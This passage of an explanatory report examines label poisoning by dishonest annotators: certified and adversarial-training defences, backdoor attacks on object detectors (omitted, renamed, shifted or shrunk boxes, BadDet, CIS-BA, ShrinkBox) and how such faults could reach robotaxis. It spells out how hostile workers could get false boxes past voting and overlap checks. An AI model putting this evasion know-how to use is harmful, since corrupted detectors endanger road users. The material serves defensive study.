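Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes that one false label is always enough to change a model's vote. This is often too pessimistic, especially when each model learns from thousands of labels. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) showed how to calculate exactly how many false labels it takes to change a very wide neural network's prediction, but the method could handle only a few hundred labelled examples.

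*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. With suitable training settings, a very wide network's answer is effectively a weighted vote of all the training labels, with more weight given to pictures that the network treats as more similar to the new one. When there are only two classes, an attacker needs the fewest changes if they change the most influential labels first. The software changes labels in that order until the answer changes, then reports how many it needed.

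They then combined these counts across models trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. In one setting, ten models together were safe against 219 label changes for half of the correctly classified test images, while 1,000 models were safe against only 173, because dividing the data so finely made each model vulnerable to false labels. Levine and Feizi's figure was higher, at 392, but it came from a different kind of model and a slightly different measure. The result suggests that a company can get a useful guarantee without training hundreds of models.

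A single network trained on the whole collection still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of CIFAR-10, whereas Levine and Feizi's method certified nothing beyond 500. With a single network, the company would also avoid having only four hydrants per model. But the guarantee is exact only for an infinitely wide network. For a real network it is an approximation, which improves as the network gets wider. The settings that make the calculation easy can also reduce accuracy somewhat on clean data.

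### Training against simulated attacks

A company can expose its model to false labels during training, hoping that it learns to resist them, instead of proving a limit on their effect. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) describes a method for this called FLORAL. It uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends mainly on a limited number of training examples.

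In each round, FLORAL finds the examples that most influence the classifier's decision boundary, flips the labels of a random half of them, and adjusts the classifier slightly to fit the altered labels. Over many rounds, the boundary comes to depend less on any particular label. The method can start from labels that an attacker has already corrupted, and Bal and colleagues report that it corrects 25–35% of those.

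FLORAL's benefit varied greatly between tests. On 2,000 artificial points in two crescent-shaped groups, with 20% of the training labels false, FLORAL finished with 86.5% accuracy and an ordinary support vector machine with 77.1%. On film reviews with 40% false labels, FLORAL finished with 86.4% and the ordinary machine with 85.8%. With 10% false labels, the two methods were equally accurate on the reviews. Bal and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, but not photographs.

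FLORAL gives no guarantee for any individual image, and these figures measure overall accuracy. An attacker who relabelled only the night hydrants would hardly change it, with or without the defence.

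## False and missing boxes in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names the object's class. Workers who label its training data mark each object's position as well as its class, so a dishonest worker has more to falsify. The worker can give a box the wrong class, move or resize it, add one where there is no object, or leave one out.

Suppose the company now wants a detector, and asks workers to draw boxes in 10,000 full street scenes that show its 1,000 hydrants.

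### How a detector learns what is background

A detector examines many candidate regions of an image and estimates how likely each one is to show each class or only background. During training, software compares these regions with the boxes workers drew, usually by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes.

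*Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (Wu, Bodla and colleagues, 2018) describes a common rule in which a candidate region takes the class of a labelled box if their overlap is greater than 0.5, and otherwise counts as background. The overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if a labelled hydrant box is 40 pixels wide and 80 tall, and a candidate region of the same size lies 8 pixels further right, they share 32 × 80 = 2,560 pixels and together cover 3,200 + 3,200 − 2,560 = 3,840. Their overlap is 2,560/3,840, or 0.67, so the region would become a training example of a hydrant.

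When an object detector is trained, any part of an image without a box counts as background, including a hydrant that a worker skipped. *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026) describes this problem in YOLO, a family of fast detectors. YOLO's loss penalises a detection wherever there is no labelled object, even if an unlabelled one is there.

### Leaving out one hydrant

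A worker might box the cars and bollards in a scene but not the hydrant. Every box in the file is correct, but during training the region around the hydrant overlaps no box by more than 0.5, so the software treats it as background. If the half-trained detector gives that region a probability of 0.90 for hydrant and 0.05 for background, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, compared with 0.11 if the hydrant had been boxed correctly. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the detector less likely to report a hydrant there.

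Leaving out a hydrant's box has the same effect on the classification loss as labelling the hydrant "background". *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) treats attacks that hide objects this way. The earlier arithmetic for classifiers is therefore a rough guide. If workers left out 60 of the 100 night hydrants, a detector that had learned to tell night hydrants from daytime ones would probably miss all the night ones.

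The damage from missing boxes depends on which regions are used in training. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector design, first picks out regions likely to contain objects and then classifies them. Wu and colleagues explain that the first stage learns from a small random sample of the background, perhaps 128 regions out of hundreds of thousands, which seldom includes an object whose box is missing. The second stage receives far fewer regions, but they include most of the real objects, so most of the harm occurs there. When the team removed 30% of the boxes from the first stage's training only, the detector performed as well as before.

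### What random errors cost

Wu and colleagues also removed boxes at random from Pascal VOC and trained the second stage on the remaining boxes. In a control run, training ignored the regions of the removed boxes, so those objects did not count as background. The table gives mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all classes.

| Boxes removed | Ordinary training | Missing objects ignored |
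|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.3 | |
| 30% | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| 40% | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| 50% | 69.1 | 74.5 |

Removing 30% of the boxes lowered the score by 4.5 points. About 2 points of the drop came from having fewer examples, since the control run lost that much too, and the other 2.5 came from training the detector to treat real objects as background. The team recovered 1.5 points by giving less weight to background regions far from any labelled box, where it is less certain that no object is present.

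Users might notice more harm than a loss of 4.5 points in mean average precision suggests. This metric depends on how the detector ranks its detections, and the detector still ranked most unboxed objects above real background. But it gave objects lower scores, so a system with a fixed score cut-off would miss more of them. Wu and colleagues advise choosing the cut-off separately for each class. They removed boxes evenly from all classes, whereas an attacker would concentrate on one.

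Ryoo, Jo and colleagues compared all four kinds of error in *Universal Noise Annotation* (2023) by adding them at random to COCO. They trained Faster R-CNN and scored it with COCO's stricter measure, which averages results over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Error, at a rate of 20% | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | |
| Boxes renamed | 35.0 | −2.4 |
| Boxes moved or resized | 35.4 | −2.0 |
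| Boxes left out | 36.1 | −1.3 |
| Boxes invented | 36.5 | −0.9 |
| All four together | 26.6 | −10.8 |

Renaming an object probably does more damage than omitting its box because it also gives another class a false example. The four errors together lowered the score by far more than 6.6 points, the sum of their separate effects. A variant of Faster R-CNN that concentrates on the hardest examples started slightly ahead on correct labels but fell to 25.3 with all four errors. Such a method gives an unboxed hydrant extra weight as an example of background.

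*Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) describes several methods that try to fill in missing boxes by adding the model's own confident detections as labels, including one in which two detectors exchange them. These methods should help when the omissions are scattered. They would do little for hydrants at night if most of those had no box, because the detectors would seldom be confident about them.

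### Which lie a second worker would notice

A second worker can check a mislabeled hydrant by looking at one box, but has to search the whole scene to find a hydrant that was left unboxed. Even if the worker finds it, the omission looks like an ordinary mistake.

Missing boxes are very common. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers re-annotate several public datasets. In COCO's 5,000 validation images, which originally had 36,781 annotated objects, they found 16,219 objects without a box and only 254 with the wrong class. Many of the missing objects were tiny or partly hidden. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that workers identified with high confidence, 2,685 had no box and 98 had the wrong class. A supervisor could therefore easily mistake 60 deliberately omitted boxes for carelessness, but would have good reason to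 be suspicious of 60 hydrants labelled "bollard".

Honest workers' oversights also help an attacker win a vote to leave an object out. Suppose that five workers draw boxes independently, that the company keeps an object if at least three of them box it, and that honest workers overlook a small, distant hydrant 20% of the time. Without an attack, the vote drops the hydrant 5.8% of the time. If 10% of workers are hostile and never box hydrants, this rises to 13.8%. Honest workers rarely mistake a clear hydrant for a bollard, so the same share of hostile workers would win a vote to relabel one as a bollard only about 1% of the time.

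A better rule against omission is to let each worker add to the previous worker's labels. Penquitt and colleagues showed each scene to workers in three rounds, with points marking the objects already found, and asked them to mark any that were missing. A hydrant then needs only one attentive worker to be marked. Under the same assumptions, it would be missed only if all three workers overlooked or ignored it, which would happen 2.2% of the time. An object that nobody marked in these rounds never reached the later stages, however many people took part in them.

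Experts who checked samples of the COCO images estimated that 13.1% of visible objects originally had no box and 6.1% still had none afterwards. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports a better result from an earlier project that covered only pedestrians. Experts searched 200 images that a crowd had re-annotated and found only two arguable omissions.

Renaming is harder to catch if the second worker sees the first one's answer. In Penquitt and colleagues' project, at least 11 people chose a class for each box and saw the class from the first stage as a suggestion. In a small comparison, showing the suggestion raised that class's share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points on average for kitchen objects and 4.5 for animals. A hostile worker who goes first could therefore lead honest workers to vote for a false class, especially for objects that are hard to recognise.

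Audits do not yet compensate for missed boxes. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences built for classifiers do not necessarily work on detectors. Penquitt and colleagues tested three audits designed for detectors, and all three did worse than listing the confident detections that matched no stored box. At its best setting on COCO, that list contained 51% of the real errors, and 38% of its entries were real errors. An audit would probably find large, clearly visible hydrants more easily than COCO's tiny objects.

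### Attacks that also change the pictures

Leaving out the box around every hydrant would expose the attack. *AutoDetect* (2025) points out that thorough testing would reveal a detector that fails on a whole class without any trigger. Most researchers have therefore studied backdoors, usually with a trigger pasted into the training pictures. A crowd worker cannot alter the pictures, so these experiments show what false boxes can teach a detector when the attacker has more control.

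In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) pasted a small chessboard pattern into pictures and changed the boxes for four different attacks. To cause false detections, they added a "person" box around the pattern. For local misnaming, they put the pattern on each object and relabelled that object "person". For global misnaming, they put one pattern in the corner and relabelled every object in the picture "person". To make the detector miss people, they put the pattern on each person and deleted that person's box. The table shows the results on COCO.

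| Aim | Training pictures altered | Success, Faster R-CNN | Success, YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a person | 10% | 95% | 96% |
| Rename the marked object | 30% | 63% | 59% |
| Rename every object | 30% | 47% | 49% |
| Make a person disappear | 20% | 80% | 57% |

Making the detector report a nonexistent person was easiest, probably because it only had to recognise the pattern, whereas hiding a person required it to learn that the pattern overrides all other visual evidence. Rare classes were also harder to hide. The team could alter only 1% of the Pascal VOC pictures to hide sheep and succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 67% for people when 20% of the pictures were altered. Hydrants are also rare, so the sheep result is the closer comparison for them.

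Chan and colleagues tried to remove such backdoors from detectors poisoned on COCO by training them further on correct data. The attacks' success rate stayed above 90% for inventing people and was still 51–63% for hiding them, but it fell below 20% for both kinds of misnaming.

Success rates for renaming can be misleading, because a detector can report the same object twice. Dunnett and colleagues repeated the local misnaming attack on three detectors and counted how often they still found the object under its true class. They also removed the boxes of marked objects of any class to make those objects disappear. (The detector called DINO below is not the DINOv2 model used in audits.)

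| Detector | Renamed object found under false class | Also found under true class | Object hidden by removing boxes | Clean score before and after removing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99% | 76% | 35% | 39.2, 37.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 99% | 45% | 40% | 37.0, 36.6 |
| DINO | 99% | 58% | 97% | 50.4, 38.0 |

An attacker who tried to make a detector report hydrants as bollards would often get one that reported both. Removing boxes worked reliably only on DINO, where the attack also lowered performance on clean images by 12 points, enough for a company to notice. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant these backdoors. Their own method succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three detectors, but it changes the training code as well as the data.

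### Attacks that change only the boxes

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, did not alter any pictures. Their trigger was an arrangement of two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. Unlike the object combinations described earlier, this trigger depends on the objects' positions as well as their presence. Software can find the arrangement from the boxes alone, by checking that the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box and that both sides of the person's box lie within the umbrella's width.

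Of COCO's 118,287 training images, 1,779 (1.5%) matched this rule. The team either relabeled the people under the umbrellas as "stop sign" or deleted their boxes, then fine-tuned two pretrained YOLO detectors on the data. The detectors' scores on clean images fell by at most 0.9 points.

In six videos with a steady trigger and varied light, distance and angle, both attacks succeeded in about 99% of frames on average. In three videos with changing umbrella positions, renaming succeeded 97–98% of the time and deletion 95–96%. The attacks also took effect in 0.5–3.9% of frames where the umbrella was in the wrong position, mostly when it was close to the right position.

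These results look much better for the attacker than Dunnett and colleagues' figures for removed boxes, but the tests were very different. Zhao and colleagues used other detectors, filmed their own videos and tried to hide only people and umbrellas. The nine videos contain 17,100 frames at 60 frames a second, less than five minutes of film, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The experiment shows that false boxes alone can plant a backdoor that works on a physical scene, but it provides little evidence of how often the attack would work on an ordinary street.

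In another test of renaming on one detector, the attack's success levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training images had false boxes. That share was more than 1,000 images in COCO but would be 90 of the company's 10,000 scenes, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the share or the number matters. They also assume that the attacker controls the finished annotations, whereas crowd workers would have to outvote the others who work on each scene or get false labels past them.

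### Small shifts that pass the check

Two honest workers almost never draw exactly the same box, so a platform has to decide how much overlap counts as agreement. If the threshold is 0.5, a worker can move the 40-pixel-wide hydrant box 8 pixels to the right and still agree with an honest colleague, because the overlap is 0.67, and could move it as far as 13 pixels. A box around only the top half of the hydrant would have an overlap of exactly 0.5.

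A stricter threshold would reject honest work on small objects. If a distant hydrant is 10 pixels wide, a sideways error of 2 pixels also reduces the overlap to 0.67. People who check boxes by eye are also lenient. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) cites experiments in which crowd workers accepted boxes with an overlap below 0.5.

Averaging several workers' boxes reduces random errors but doesn't remove a shift that accomplices make together. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026) attributes box errors to the individual annotator, not the image, and uses averages to reduce them. If two of five workers move every hydrant box 8 pixels right, the average moves 3.2 pixels. The median stays close to the honest boxes, but it moves 8 pixels if a third worker does the same. *Bayesian Detector Combination for Object Detection with Crowdsourced Annotations*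 (2024) estimates each worker's usual errors and corrects for them. Someone who shifts only hydrants would look accurate overall, so the company would need a separate estimate for each class.

An error of this size can matter in driver-assistance systems that estimate the distance to a car from the height of its box, because a smaller box makes the car seem further away. In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) shrank the boxes of some cars in training pictures just enough to add about 5 metres to the estimate, and pasted a patch on those cars as a trigger. In one example the box lost 34% of its area, a change the team found hard to see by eye. If the smaller box lies inside the original, their overlap is 0.66, which would pass a threshold of 0.5.

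When 4% of the eligible cars were altered, one detector drew boxes closer to the false size than to the true size 96% of the time when the patch was present. At success rates of 95% or more, the average error in distance rose from under 2 metres to at least 5 metres. The pictures were altered as well as the boxes, so the experiment does not show that a crowd worker could cause these errors by shrinking boxes alone.

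The company's tests could miss a shift, just as its agreement rule could. A detector that draws every hydrant box 8 pixels too far right gets a perfect score at an overlap threshold of 0.5, but it fails at six of the ten thresholds in COCO's stricter score, so using that score would help expose the shift. Comparing workers' average errors would also help. If an honest worker's boxes are typically off by 5 pixels in either direction, the average error over five hydrants is typically about 2 pixels, so a consistent shift of 8 would stand out even though each box looks acceptable.

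## Why driving systems are exposed, and how far

Suppose a robotaxi developer installs a detector that misses fire hydrants at night because workers poisoned its training labels. The car combines the detector's output with data from other sensors that measure the same street, and other software tracks each object over time, predicts where it will go and plans a path around it. The false labels cause harm on the road only if they still affect how the car drives despite these other sensors and software.

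### From a label to the brakes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing laser pulses. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), a network in its current system called the sensor fusion encoder combines data from all three over time and produces objects, their meanings and other data for later stages. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows another network that uses these results to predict what other road users will do and to choose driving actions.

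Workers who label combined camera and lidar data often draw a three-dimensional box around an object in the lidar points and give it a class. That box can then serve as the training label for every sensor's data. If a worker leaves out a hydrant, training may treat it as background in both the lidar points and the camera image. Extra sensors therefore protect less against false labels than against a fault in one sensor, such as a dirty lens.

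Tracking software links detections from successive frames into one object and estimates its speed. Tracking compensates well for random misses. If a detector had an independent 10% chance of missing a hydrant in each frame, it would miss the hydrant in five given frames in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. A poisoned detector misses the hydrant for the same reason in every frame, so tracking helps much less.

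The next step, prediction, depends heavily on the class. Suppose a person steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the software has classified that person as a bollard, so it predicts no movement. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from that speed, which leaves about 1.2 seconds to start braking if braking alone is to prevent a collision. The sensors may detect the movement in time, but the false class leaves less time to respond.

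A fatal crash in March 2018 shows how much can depend on this step. A self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had registered something in the road. Sophos' *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists* summarises the federal report, which found that the software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and failed to predict her path. The braking system also could not respond to an imminent collision. Nothing in this account suggests that false labels, deliberate or accidental, played a part.

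Finally, the planner chooses a path and a speed. It must account for which spaces are occupied, and an object's class hardly matters for this. But it must also follow traffic rules, many of which apply only to one class of object.

### Hydrants, pedestrians and stop signs

A hydrant is one of the safer objects for a robotaxi to misidentify because it is solid, doesn't move, and usually stands where the car has no reason to drive. Waymo (2026) describes lidar as providing three-dimensional geometry, cameras as providing meaning, and radar as providing velocity. The return time of a laser pulse doesn't depend on any label, so the car can still detect that something is there.

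Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives the lidar's range as up to 300 metres in all directions. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 22 seconds. A hydrant is small and would probably show up clearly only from much closer, but even at 50 metres the car would be more than three seconds away.

The planner can use this measurement only if the software passes it on. Lidar also detects steam, heavy rain and drifting plastic bags, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable, so the software has to discard some points. If it learned which points to discard from the same false labels, it might discard the hydrant too. A simple rule that treats any solid shape above the road surface as an obstacle would avoid this problem because it needs no labels.

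A car that relies on cameras alone, as Tesla's do, has no laser measurements as a backup. It can instead use a general obstacle detector, which marks space as occupied without identifying what is there. Such a detector could protect against a hydrant labelled "background" if it was trained on measured distances, but it would offer less protection if it was trained on the boxes that the workers drew.

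Lidar may not keep a robotaxi from blocking a hydrant when the car pulls over to let a passenger out. The sensor can measure the distance to a post at the kerb to within centimetres without identifying the post as a hydrant.

The same problem is more dangerous with a stop sign. Lidar detects a thin plate on a pole at the roadside, outside the car's path, and the car needs the object's class to know that it must stop. A map can supply this information. In an early safety report, Waymo (2017) described how its staff built detailed maps of an area, including its traffic lights and stop signs, before the cars drove there. But a map made in advance does not include temporary signs at roadworks or show whether a traffic light is red.

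| Error | What lidar would still show | Likely harm | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant read as background | A fixed post | Car parks beside it | A map that marks hydrants |
| Pedestrian read as bollard | An upright object, then its movement | Late braking | Tracking, radar |
| Stop sign read as background | A plate on a pole | Car fails to stop | A map that marks stop signs |
| Empty road read as pedestrian | Nothing | Needless braking | A rule that compares camera and lidar |

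Waymo's cars also interpret scenes with a vision-language model, which handles images and text together and was trained using Google's Gemini, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo says that Gemini's general knowledge helps the model interpret rare and unfamiliar situations. The model has probably learned what a hydrant is from far more material than any driving dataset contains, so a few false boxes should affect it less. But Waymo relies on the sensor fusion encoder for quick reactions, and the slower vision-language model may not help when the car has a second to brake.

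Some developers want one network to go straight from sensor data to steering. Such a network, if trained only on recordings of human driving, would have no hydrant labels for a worker to falsify, but also no list of objects for an engineer to inspect. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, since it has spent more than 15 years on its own approach, but its published design does include a separate check of correctness and safety while the car is driving.

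### Do image puzzles train driverless cars?

Google has confirmed only part of the common belief that people train its driverless cars when they click on traffic lights to enter a website. An older, undated Google page, *Easy on humans*, said that each solved reCAPTCHA puzzle helps "annotate images, and build machine learning datasets". It said that this work improved maps, preserved books and helped to solve hard AI problems. It also said that research communities benefited from the labelled images, but it did not mention cars.

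Waymo has not confirmed the rest. It declined to do so when the writer Mark Healy asked about the claim for an undated article, apparently from 2018, and said only that it used many different labelling methods. Healy still wrote that the claim was "confirmed", without citing anyone at Google. One of his interviewees, the computer-vision engineer Michael Cutter, suspected that Google used the clicks to double-check its classifiers. If so, a false click would have corrupted a test rather than the training data.

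Later articles add little. MotorBiscuit's *How Google's reCAPTCHA System Is Advancing Self-Driving Cars* acknowledges that Google has not confirmed the use described in its headline. *Why am I clicking traffic lights?*, from Prosopo, which sells a competitor to reCAPTCHA, reports that Google has publicly denied this use, but cites no statement. The same page tells readers they have been labelling data for Google's self-driving cars for a decade.

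The evidence about clicks made today is better. In *reCAPTCHA Enterprise puts users first*, Khormaee and Malenfant (2021) wrote on behalf of Google that the Enterprise version was "a pure security product" and that Google used its data only for security and for improving the product. That promise did not cover other versions.

On 2 April 2026 Google became a "data processor" for reCAPTCHA, meaning it handles visitors' data on behalf of the website's owner. *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (Sheik, 2026) announced the change and noted that Google had already moved customers with older keys onto its cloud platform, so the new terms should cover them too. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Google may process customer data only as needed to provide and maintain the service and keep its security effective. Neither page specifies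 what happens to visitors' clicks on the images. Using them to improve reCAPTCHA's own defences would fit within those limits, but using them to train a robotaxi would be hard to justify.

Earlier reCAPTCHA clicks may have helped to train driving systems, but nobody has shown that they did. A false click would also have had to pass reCAPTCHA's acceptance rule before it could affect training. Someone who deliberately picks the wrong squares today probably affects only reCAPTCHA itself.

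### Who labels driving data

Developers of driving systems disclose little about who draws the bounding boxes in their data. In research on label errors, the clearest evidence comes from *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), by researchers at Stanford and Toyota. The paper examined Lyft Level 5, a public driving dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, and a second, unpublished dataset. Leading commercial labelling vendors had annotated both.

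An outsider who wanted to falsify a vendor's labels from the inside would need to be hired, assigned to the right project and then given the right scenes.

Once inside, however, a dishonest worker may face fewer checks. Suppose one worker labels each scene and one reviewer checks it, 10% of the people in each job are hostile, and honest reviewers overlook a missing box around a small hydrant 20% of the time. Hostile workers then leave out the boxes for 10% of all hydrants. Of those omissions, 28% survive review: 10% because the reviewer is also hostile, and 18% because an honest reviewer overlooks them. Deliberate omissions would therefore leave about 2.8% of all hydrants without a box. If five workers voted on each clearly visible hydrant and 10% of workers were hostile, the majority would wrongly reject only 0.9% of hydrants.

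The vendor itself could do far more harm, because it delivers the finished labels and doesn't have to outvote other annotators. A developer can protect itself by comparing the vendor's labels with those from a second vendor or its own staff on a sample of scenes. The developer's staff would be the hardest group for an outsider to join.

Automatic labelling reduces the number of people involved. A model that labels recorded drives has an advantage over the one in the car because it can spend longer on each frame and use later sensor data. A hydrant that is a few dim pixels at 80 metres becomes obvious once the car has driven up to it. But if the labelling model was trained on images where hydrants at night had no boxes, it could repeat the omission across millions of new frames.

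Public driving datasets are more open to poisoning. Students and small companies download them without knowing who labelled each scene, and anyone can publish an altered copy, even someone who never worked on the labels.

### Honest errors that survived checking

Audits of driving datasets have found many wrong and missing labels, which shows that false labels can survive whatever checks the datasets' builders used. The errors appear to be honest mistakes, so they are not evidence of deliberate poisoning.

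Roboflow (2020), a company that makes computer-vision tools, checked all 15,000 images in a dataset released by the online school Udacity and found problems in 4,986 (33%). Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no box drawn around them. Some boxes surrounded nothing, appeared twice or were far too large. The dataset had no labels at all for 217 images (1.4%) that contained cars, trucks, street lights or pedestrians.

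These figures do not describe the data behind commercial robotaxis. Udacity told Sophos that it had created the dataset years earlier for teaching, that the project had been inactive for three years and that its car ran only on a closed test track. Brad Dwyer, the Roboflow cofounder who published the audit, said the dataset was particularly poor compared with those he had seen in other fields. He had not examined other driving datasets and hoped that companies with cars on the road were more careful.

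Professional labelling reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. The Stanford and Toyota researchers built a tool called Fixy to find them. Engineers describe the features of a plausible label, and Fixy learns the usual values of those features from existing labels and models. A pedestrian's box as large as a van, for example, would be improbable. In the two datasets from commercial vendors, Fixy found up to 75% of the errors it targeted, and its precision was twice that of hand-written rules. The researchers said some of the errors could have caused safety violations.

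The newer re-annotation of COCO by Penquitt and colleagues points the same way, although COCO is not a driving dataset.

If the company's 10,000 street scenes had labeling problems at the same rate as Udacity's, about 3,300 would have some problem and about 145 would have no boxes. The 60 night hydrants that attackers left unboxed would then look like ordinary labeling mistakes.

Yet even an incomplete audit could defeat that attack. Of the 100 night hydrants, 60 have no box and 40 do. If the model follows the majority among similar objects, the company needs to find and restore only 11 of the missing boxes, which leaves 49 hydrants without a box and 51 with one. If it deletes the faulty scenes instead, it has to find 21, because deletion adds no correct examples. Correcting a scene takes more work than deleting it, but it can be nearly twice as effective when the two counts are close.

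### Between the false label and the failure

Months or years can pass between a worker's false answer and a car's mistake. By then the worker may have left, the vendor may have deleted its records, and the developer may have trained many versions of its software on the same labels. Copies make the problem worse. When Roboflow published its audit of Udacity's dataset, users of the code-sharing site that hosted it had already copied it 1,800 times. Roboflow released a corrected version, but anyone who had trained on the original had to hear about it and retrain.

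The delay can also work against the attacker. Robotaxi companies constantly collect new data, and an attack on a small group works only while false labels are the majority in that group. Only 21 new night hydrants with correct boxes would bring the correct examples to 61, against 60 without a box. A larger attack, or one on a trigger that rarely appears in new recordings, would last longer.

Simulation gives developers another chance to find the fault. Waymo (2026) says that its software drives billions of virtual miles and practises complex situations long before meeting them on public roads. The simulator it introduces, the Waymo World Model, generates both camera and lidar images. An engineer who places a hydrant in a dark virtual street knows it is there, so this test does not depend on the workers who labelled the training data. It will expose the fault only if someone thinks to include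 hydrants at night and checks whether the car recognises them. Checking only that the car avoids a collision is not enough, because lidar could prevent the collision even if the detector missed every hydrant.

Real driving tests the whole system, but a rare fault can be hidden in the totals. In Waymo's own comparison, reported by Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. Tsui's earlier figures, for more than 170 million miles, show reductions of 82% to 92% for three kinds of crash. These are good results for the fleet as a whole, but they provide very little evidence about how the cars handle hydrants at night.

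Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and the robotaxis had 180, a reduction of 82%. If a poisoned class then caused five more, the reduction would be 81.5%, and nobody would notice a problem. A car that blocked a hydrant without hitting anything would not be counted in the comparison.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Claims Journal attributes the recall to a software issue (*Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*, 2026). Two more recalls followed in November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Both involved situations in which a car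 has to understand a temporary instruction, which it can't do just by measuring the shape of a sign or a traffic officer.

Nobody appears to have publicly traced any crash or recall, including these, to poisoned labels. This is only weak reassurance, because "software issue" can cover many causes and an investigator would have to search the training data to find a false label. The known cases do show that a fault in understanding rare scenes can reach public roads despite simulation, testing and three kinds of sensor. Waymo is taking its sixth-generation system into more varied places, including cities with extreme winter weather (Waymo, 2026), where snow will half bury some of the objects that cars must recognise.

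A robotaxi is therefore a difficult target for an attacker among the crowdsourced labelers. The most plausible damage is that the car breaks a traffic rule or reacts late to one kind of object. A small developer has far less protection if it downloads a public dataset, relies on cameras alone and tests only overall accuracy.

### Rules on training data

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires training data for high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible, and requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. These duties have not yet taken effect and will not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules. Regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those rules.

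UN Regulation 155, which the EU and Japan apply to new cars, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks that come from their suppliers. A labelling vendor could count as a supplier, although the regulation mainly concerns attacks on the vehicle and its connected systems. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals more directly with AI in road vehicles and covers how developers should specify, collect and check their datasets. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. Neither document sets a maximum share of false labels.
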